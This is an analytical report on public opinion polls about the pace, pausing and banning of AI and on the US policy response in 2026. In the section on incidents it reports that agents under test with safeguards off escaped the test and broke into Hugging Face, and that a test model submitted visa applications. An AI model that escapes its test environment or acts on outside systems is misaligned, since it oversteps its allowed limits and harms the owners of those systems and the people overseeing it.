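Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled them from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64 percent said the pace was too fast, 27 percent said it was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

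People who think AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want the government to intervene. News reports can conflate the two views. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70 percent of people under 30 thought AI should be slowed, but that figure was apparently the share who said it was developing too fast.

Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do and offered four options. Of respondents, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

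Politico's poll seems to contradict this, because 48 percent favoured a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent did not know. But the options, as reported, did not include slower development, and many of the 47 percent in the Quinnipiac poll would presumably have chosen the pause. TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* adds that the poll gave a reason for pausing, that AI was already good enough and a halt would reduce the risks, and a reason for continuing, that advanced AI could bring important benefits.

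Support for a ban depends even more on what "ban" means. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. The main result, reported in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), was that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30 percent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop it, while 34 percent would allow it once developers had confirmed that people could control it.

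This 64 percent is a fair measure of support for the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but not of support for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would make the ban permanent.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about that bill in September 2026. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, with support from 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans. But the pollsters asked about the bill's temporary pause and its permanent ban in a single question, so the poll doesn't measure support for a permanent ban alone.

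In a third poll, at the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette, the firm that had carried out the Future of Life Institute's survey, asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it. The poll did not cover government action, and someone who opposes companies building superintelligence may want to outlaw it or may want a government laboratory to build it instead.

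| What pollsters asked about | Result | Who ran or paid for the poll |
|---|---|---|
| The pace companies should follow | 47% slow down; 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety | Quinnipiac University Poll, independent |
| A pause or continued development | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know | Politico, a news organisation |
| An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% support | Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a ban |
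| When to develop superhuman AI, if ever | 30% never; 34% only after it is proven controllable | Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a ban |
| A pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support; 25% oppose | Data for Progress, works for progressive causes |
| Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Bryson Gillette, a communications firm |

The public clearly prefers slower development to the present pace. Close to a majority supports a pause, even in a poll that gave people a reason to oppose it. A large minority supports a permanent ban when people can choose a conditional ban instead.

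### Whether campaigners' polls give different results

The Future of Life Institute found 16 points more support for a pause than Politico did. This gap is not good evidence that the institute biased the answers, because the two surveys asked the question differently and took place almost a year apart. Politico made people choose between approaches, while the institute asked about each one separately, so respondents could support several. In the institute's survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent supported both, even though development cannot continue slowly and stop at the same time.

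Before giving their views, the institute's respondents also read a description of superhuman AI, which said that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. This may have alarmed some of them. But the pollsters also asked about potential benefits, and people took these just as seriously. Sixty-six percent saw possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 67 percent saw solving major scientific challenges as a good reason to develop it.

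The institute found that people who scored well on a test of what AI can do were more likely to worry about extinction. In the top group, 79 percent called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent in the bottom group. The test asked, among other things, whether AI could already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who had read warnings about AI would do better on it, so the score partly measured exposure to those warnings, and the finding may not mean that people become more worried as they learn more. Among those who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high share, 46 percent, supported unrestricted development.

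Support for regulation is no higher in campaigners' polls than in independent ones, and few people object to a safety measure when a pollster asks about it on its own. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates stricter AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Quinnipiac, an independent pollster, found that 86 percent also wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails.

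The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. This format makes it harder for respondents to agree with every proposal, though the sponsor still decides which alternatives to include.

A campaigning sponsor therefore probably influences which questions get asked, and which results lead the press release, more than how people answer. Surveys by academics with no policy to promote can give a calmer impression. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans saw both risks and benefits in AI. About half disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

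### Whether opinion has changed

The Future of Life Institute mentions a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37 percent of adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's figure eighteen months later was 73 percent, but its question was about a potential threat to humanity's survival, which is easier to agree with. Because the questions differ, the two figures don't show how much of the increase is real.

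Another comparison suggests no change. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization. The October 2026 figure of 62 percent is almost the same, after more than three years of rapid progress in AI. Those questions probably differed too, and the second figure covers only voters.

A small difference in the answers that polls offer can create a false trend. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI, and 57 percent called it too fast. Six months later, 64 percent said the same in the AP-NORC poll. But 15 percent of the March respondents had said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the September poll chose one of the three main answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 67 percent in March and 65 percent in September.

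Older surveys suggest that Americans were once less decided. AI Impacts cites a 2018 survey in which 31 percent supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and 27 percent opposed it. The rest had no clear view. After ChatGPT's release, 49 percent of Americans called the pace of AI too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down, according to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). The wording of the questions varied too much to say how far opinion moved between any two of these dates.

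Quinnipiac's own polls give firmer evidence. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good. In September 2026, 53 percent thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. Most of the rise therefore came before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of that summer.

The best evidence comes from the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers asked adults the same questions twice in 2026. They surveyed 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. Expectations of AI and views on regulation were "essentially unchanged", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

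| Answer | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Would oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes are small enough to be chance, but the third is far too large. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a slightly larger rise when it compared each person's two answers. So the survey could detect a change in opinion, and opinion about AI's overall effects did not move much that spring. But the second round ended on 19 July, too early to show how people reacted to the summer's worst incidents, and neither round asked about extinction.

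### How much AI matters to voters

An opinion has little political effect if voters care more about other things. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not name it. Among all those who expected extinction, roughly one in 14 named AI.

Several explanations are possible. Some people may have given a quick answer about extinction that they did not believe. Others may have meant their answer but think no politician can prevent extinction, or expect it long after the next election. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but did not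 show how badly this would hurt Republicans once it happened.

Data centres already affect people's lives, and they mattered much more in the midterm elections of November 2026. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which drew on interviews with thousands of voters. But when CBS News (2026) asked voters to choose their most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

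As with fear of extinction, the figure depends on the question asked. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, but they can name only one or two as the most important. A candidate who saw only the share of voters who call AI a major factor would overestimate how many votes it was likely to decide.

Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence of support for limits on AGI. Earlier in the year, CBS News found that people disliked the idea of a local data centre because of its effects on the environment and resources. Someone could object to those effects while having no opinion about the models inside the building. Still, voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Campaigners for a pause may gain allies from local opposition, but a developer could satisfy some of those allies by building the data centre somewhere else.

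Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. In the ABC poll, 26 percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 19 percent trusted Republicans more, and about half trusted neither. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 80 percent of his most committed supporters approved, and those are the voters his party most needs to keep.

### Opinion outside the United States

British opinion seems close to American opinion. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Sixty percent would ban the development of AI smarter than people, and 87 percent wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Because ControlAI campaigns for a ban, it is fairer to compare its poll with American campaigners' polls than with Quinnipiac's.

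People in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people in China online, and its respondents there are more urban and better educated than the general population. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 44 points. But the question was about everyday products, and people who like those may still fear superintelligence.

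National wealth does not explain these differences very well. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. South Korea is also rich, with a large technology industry, and its people have had plenty of chances to use AI.

In poorer countries, many people have not yet heard enough about AI to have a firm opinion. Only 12 percent of Kenyans told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans. A Kenyan majority for or against a pause would therefore be weak evidence of how people would feel after a public debate. Kenya's government signed the Finnish–Norwegian call the following year, but probably not in response to strong demand from voters.

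## Whether the public wants international rules

Most polls about slowing or banning AI ask what companies or the respondent's own government should do, so they do not show whether people who want strict rules prefer national or international ones, or have no preference. The best evidence on this comes from a survey in seven countries. People in five of them preferred international rules, while people in China preferred national rules and people in the United States had no clear preference.

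### How the seven-country experiment worked

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a proposal affects people's choices by showing them pairs of proposals with randomly varied features. A survey company questioned 14,239 adults online in December 2025, including at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

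Respondents first learned that some proposals involved "rules set nationally by each country" and others "rules agreed internationally by many countries". They then considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each topic they read a short text on the benefits and dangers, and compared three pairs of proposals. This is one such pair:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
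| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where the rules would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. A single choice doesn't reveal whether someone who chose Proposal 1 here wanted safety, trusted governments more than companies, or preferred national rules. But a computer combined the features at random, so international proposals were as likely as national ones to aim at safety or to put governments in charge. If respondents chose international proposals more often overall, it must have been because the proposals were international.

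### A strong wish for safety and a weak one for international rules

Across the seven countries, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, but only 2.9 points more likely if it was international rather than national.

In three sevenths of the pairs, both proposals were national or both were international, so scope could not affect the choice. When one was national and the other international, the published figures imply that people chose the international one about 53 percent of the time. They chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time. Most people would apparently give up international rules to get rules that promote safety. In the researchers' model of government proposals, national safety rules have a 56 percent chance of being chosen, compared with 47 percent for international rules that promote innovation.

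The preference for international rules was mild. Making a proposal international raised its average rating by 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers shuffled the three topics, and respondents favoured international rules by roughly 2 percentage points on the first topic they saw but by 5 on the last. The preference shifted within a few minutes, so many people probably did not hold a firm view.

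Inattention does not explain the weak result. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences only slightly stronger.

The results for each country matter more than the average:

| Country | Safety over innovation, in percentage points | International over national rules, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 |
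| India | +3.0 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4 (could be chance) |
| China | +1.3 (could be chance) | −4.0 |

The American result has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so a preference as large as Germany's would have shown up clearly. An average near zero could mean that most Americans do not care where the rules come from, or that those who want international rules and those who want national ones cancel each other out. In either case, an American president who negotiated an agreement would face neither a public opposed to international rules on principle nor a strong public demand for them.

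Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international rules because their countries lead in AI. People often also judge trade and environmental agreements by their own country's competitive position. The explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two leading powers, and the two publics answered differently. Chinese respondents also had by far the strongest preference for rules made by governments rather than companies, at 10.5 points. They may simply have had confidence in their own state's rules.

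The researchers conclude that the main regulatory approaches do not match what citizens want. In the United States, that criticism applies well to safety, which Americans put far ahead of innovation. It applies much less to the choice between national and international rules. The US government's preference for national rules does not contradict American opinion, and Chinese respondents favored national rules more than their government's calls for international cooperation would suggest.

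### What the results can say about AGI

The experiment covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, but not AGI or superintelligence. People might want different rules for a system that could escape human control than for software that screens job applicants.

The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare (5.0 points) than in the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6). Lundgren and Tallberg think this is because military AI most obviously affects other countries. By that reasoning, people who believed AGI threatened everyone might want international rules even more.

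The two leading powers did not follow this pattern. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans still showed no clear preference. They answered this way even though the introduction to that topic mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, which are reasons states might want to act together. A danger that crosses borders can also make people want their own government in charge of the response.

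The phrase "international level" is also vague, since it could mean shared testing standards or foreign inspectors in a country's data centres. The proposals did not say what would happen if one country broke the rules. Choosing the international option was therefore much easier than accepting a treaty with verified limits would be.

### Treaties and sovereignty

The survey mentioned a drawback of cooperation once, when Lundgren and Tallberg asked before the experiment whether the respondent's country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Respondents who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed showed almost no such preference.

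This is moderately good news for advocates of a treaty, because it suggests that many of their supporters already accept some loss of sovereignty. But the question was about global problems in general, without specifying how much sovereignty a country would lose. Someone might accept a shared limit on pollution and still object to foreigners inspecting a military computer. Confidence in the United Nations made only a modest difference, so distrust of the UN probably does not explain most of the reluctance.

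An earlier American survey seems to show much stronger support. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers who should manage the risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Only about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of researchers chose technology companies.

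Several differences between the two surveys could explain the gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about the risks of advanced AI, which is closer to AGI than policing or office work. But they put treaties and NGOs in a single option, so a voter who trusted independent charities would have counted as a supporter of international management. Their sample of voters was also a fifth the size of the American sample in the conjoint experiment.

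Some of those voters may have chosen international bodies because they distrusted their own government. The voters were warier of national governments than the researchers were. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites surveys in which only 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and the share in Singapore was 81 percent. An American who distrusts Washington might like the idea of an international body without having considered what it could require of the United States.

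### When the question mentions China

Two American polls in September 2026 asked about competition, and their results seem to conflict. In a CBS News/YouGov poll, most respondents said that the United States must develop AI and do so faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent prioritized developing AI safely over staying ahead.

The CBS result, as reported, shows that Americans want to compete, but not what they would give up to win. The Reuters/Ipsos result reflects a trade-off between two aims. Someone who wants the United States to beat China but sees no point in winning with a system that nobody can control would be in the majority in both polls. The difference between the results is therefore not evidence that people changed their minds or that either poll was wrong.

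Neither result measures support for a treaty, because people can put safety first and still want their own government to ensure it, as the American answers in the conjoint experiment suggest. The phrase "staying ahead" is also vague about what falling behind would mean. Fewer people would probably be willing to risk a Chinese lead if the question described it as a military danger.

Americans in the CBS poll wanted to slow AI development, but they also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both if its lead were large enough or if China slowed down too, which a treaty is meant to bring about. Few respondents are likely to have reasoned this far, but an agreement that bound both countries would come closer to satisfying both wishes than an American pause alone.

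Other polls suggest that competition with China is a concern, but not the main one, for most Americans. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, people rated several priorities separately. Eight in ten said human control was extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, while most people in both parties rated human control highly.

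Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent called this extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important.

Many Americans also doubt that their country has a lead to protect. In the same survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent saw them as about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. In a Gallup survey reported in Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), 15 percent were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

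These beliefs could raise or lower support for an agreement. Opponents of a pause warn that it would cost the United States its lead, but that warning is less persuasive to someone who thinks China is already ahead. The same person might support a treaty to hold China back, or might want the United States to speed up and overtake it. The polls do not show which reaction is more common.

### When fear of AI supports an arms race

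A survey on military AI offers some evidence that fear does not automatically make people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the answers of 9,000 people surveyed in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7 for how appropriate they were. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Most people seemed willing to accept military AI, particularly when it did not kill anyone or when a person made the final decision.

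People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use once the analysis accounted for their other attitudes, although the researchers had expected them to be more opposed. The questions about risk covered unemployment, political manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. Each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.45 points for belief in AI's benefits.

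One explanation is that people who think AI is powerful expect rival armies to use it and do not want their own to go without. This would be the public's version of the argument for national leadership. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that some people regard AI as important in every way and rate both its risks and its uses highly. The survey questioned each person only once and did not vary what they read, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

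People who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, which suggests that rivalry mattered there. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States, so a general fear of China does not seem to drive support for military AI.

Respondents with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were also slightly more supportive of military AI, so support for one does not necessarily mean opposition to the other. A government might therefore win support for an agreement limiting some military uses of AI without persuading people to give up the rest. The survey did not ask about treaties, but its results suggest that the public would resist a ban on machines that kill without human approval less than wider limits on military AI. Such a ban could still leave companies free to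 build AGI.

### How firm support might be under pressure

People seem more willing to give up innovation than sovereignty for AI rules. In the conjoint experiment, people in most countries readily gave up innovation for safety, but those who rejected a loss of sovereignty showed almost no preference for international AI rules.

Public support for international rules could be even harder to maintain if a rival cheated. None of the three studies (the conjoint experiment, the military study and the 2024 survey) covered what a country should do if another broke an agreement. Advocates of national leadership can reasonably suspect that some of this support would disappear if respondents pictured China training a dangerous model in secret. Advocates of a treaty can reply that a fair question would also mention inspections and penalties.

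A survey could test both claims by dividing people at random into four groups. The first would consider an agreement between the United States and China to pause the most advanced AI, with no further details. The second would also learn that China might cheat, the third that foreign inspectors would enter American data centres, and the fourth would learn both. Comparing the groups would show how much each detail reduced support, and whether inspections restored support among people who feared cheating or lowered it among those who cared about sovereignty. Asking the same questions in China would be just as important, because respondents there preferred national rules even when the proposals didn't mention inspectors.

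## Whether warnings, incidents and public opinion have changed policy

In the second half of 2026, American politicians came under several kinds of pressure to act on AI at once. AI agents broke into a company's systems, employees and company heads asked for a slower pace, and voters elected a new Congress. By early December the United States had a voluntary accord with the largest AI companies, a new White House task force and an official instruction to report rogue models. Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI.

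| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of pressure or response |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| July | More than 1,200 AI company employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Warning |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Warning |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Company request |
| 14 September | Trump rejects guardrails on Truth Social | Social media post |
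| 29 September | Trump and company heads sign the White House accord | Voluntary promise |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of the "Super Intelligence Force" | New task force |
| By 13 October | The force tells companies to report and fix rogue behaviour | Government instruction |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Vote |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates for carrying out the accord | Voluntary promise |

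None of these responses is a statute or a treaty. The closest to an international commitment was September's agreement with China to hold talks and report incidents.

### What the warnings did in Congress

Expert warnings are meant to change politicians' beliefs in time to prevent harm. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for international work on pacing AI research, but two months later Trump rejected any global scheme.

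Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, reached a much larger audience. His post saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams.

Senators were already working on a response. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Common Dreams describes a bill planned by the Republican majority leader, John Thune, with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have given developers a legal duty to prevent catastrophic outcomes and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed party leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment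 on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

More than 100 Democrats urged the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess for the midterm campaign, but he sent members home. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a joint bill before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's opposition as well as the lack of consensus.

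The warnings probably helped to make strong proposals respectable among Republican leaders, but none became law. Trump responded partly by changing the vocabulary. He first suggested the name "Super Intelligence" to calm the fears that industry leaders had raised, according to Shamik in *‘Accuracy in language’*.

### What the incidents changed

An incident gives officials a specific failure to fix. OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards for an internal test of its agents' ability to find software flaws. According to another Common Dreams article, about 1,200 agents set up a message board and exchanged techniques, and some escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. An obvious remedy would have been to require companies to monitor their models properly during such tests.

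The government did not impose that duty, but the accord includes something like it. Companies are to appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, according to Görgen. In December they also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The summer's incidents probably influenced these promises, since the promises fit them so closely. Those incidents included visits by OpenAI's agents to websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI confirmed three days before the accord.

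The clearest link between an incident and an official act came in October, when the "Super Intelligence Force" told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It was responding to a case in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Gold called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

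The visa applications seem much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, yet they produced a faster response. Two likely reasons are that they involved the government's own work and that Trump had just created a body to respond to such incidents. But Congress has not passed a law requiring companies to report them, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it also asked the president's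 science advisers to study three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The third area is close to what campaigners mean by loss of control, so the administration is at least studying the danger. *The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026), a newsletter that draws on Politico, reports that the charter also covers overregulation, so the task force could recommend fewer rules. It should report in mid-February 2027 unless it takes more time.

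The government moved faster on a different kind of scandal. On 29 October the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and House leaders from both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Officials may already have been preparing the rule, but an incident still seems more likely to produce binding action when the remedy serves an existing government goal, in this case keeping chips from China.

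### Why companies asked for rules and got an accord

When an industry asks for regulation, it removes what is usually the strongest opposition to it. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. Altman agreed within an hour and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the essay, though other company heads were less enthusiastic.

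Two days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and claimed only China was happy about it. Vice-President JD Vance called companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse.

By the end of the month the administration had accepted a small part of what Amodei wanted. Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, which committees of their own boards would review, but did not promise to slow down. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

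The dates set in December make the promises easier to check. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The accord gives the government less access than it had already sought, since it does not entitle officials to see even the auditors' reports. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Trump had signed an order encouraging developers to let officials examine advanced models for 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had set 90 days. Outsiders also had trouble judging the government's own reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows that in September advocates were still asking the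 White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models.

### Whether the companies' warnings are self-serving

People often suspect that companies asking for regulation want rules that will hurt their competitors. A large company can afford an audit more easily than a small one, and a licensing system could keep new companies out altogether. Anthropic has also put money behind its views as a backer of Public First, a political funding group that spent more than $63 million in the midterms on candidates who favour stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

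The first reply is that lawmakers can write rules that spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models, so its main burden would fall on companies like Anthropic. Anthropic would also lose money if it kept to a slower pace.

The industry is also divided. Brockman, the president of one of the biggest companies, helps to fund Leading the Future, a rival group that spent at least $54 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation. His funding makes it less likely that the warnings were a joint plan to protect those companies.

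These replies do not entirely remove the suspicion. A rule that applies only to the most advanced models could still stop a challenger from catching up, and a company already ahead might gain from a general slowdown. It therefore makes sense to judge each proposal by whom it would bind and who would check compliance. The accord is weak by that test because the companies choose their own auditors.

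Distrust of companies can also be a reason to regulate them. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in December that Huang's conduct showed why technology billionaires could not police themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Vance also distrusts the companies, but he suspects they would use regulation for their own ends. If he is right about their motives, that is a poor reason to let them regulate themselves.

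### What the midterm elections changed

Voters can pressure politicians by threatening to remove them, and the US midterm results of 3 November 2026 looked like a strong case of this. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas appealed to voters' unease about data centres and defeated sitting Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

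But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and more voters named the economy as their most important issue. Spending on AI is not a clear measure of how much the issue mattered either. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, which had two races still undecided. Leading the Future looks more successful partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI groups had lost, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the article covers only some of the races.

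The two groups opposed each other most directly in a New York Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost, which is evidence that support for AI safety does not reliably win elections, though the vote took place before the attack on Hugging Face.

Voters changed policy most directly on data centres, passing more than 40 local measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). About half were in Ohio (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026). Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Senators had introduced the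 bill in September, so the election result cannot have prompted it. Neither the local measures nor the bill deals with loss of control over AI.

The election has also affected plans for safety legislation. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require companies to report more incidents, and to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. It would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not accepted the changes by the end of November. The bill is now stronger but may have lost some of the Republican support it would need to survive a veto.

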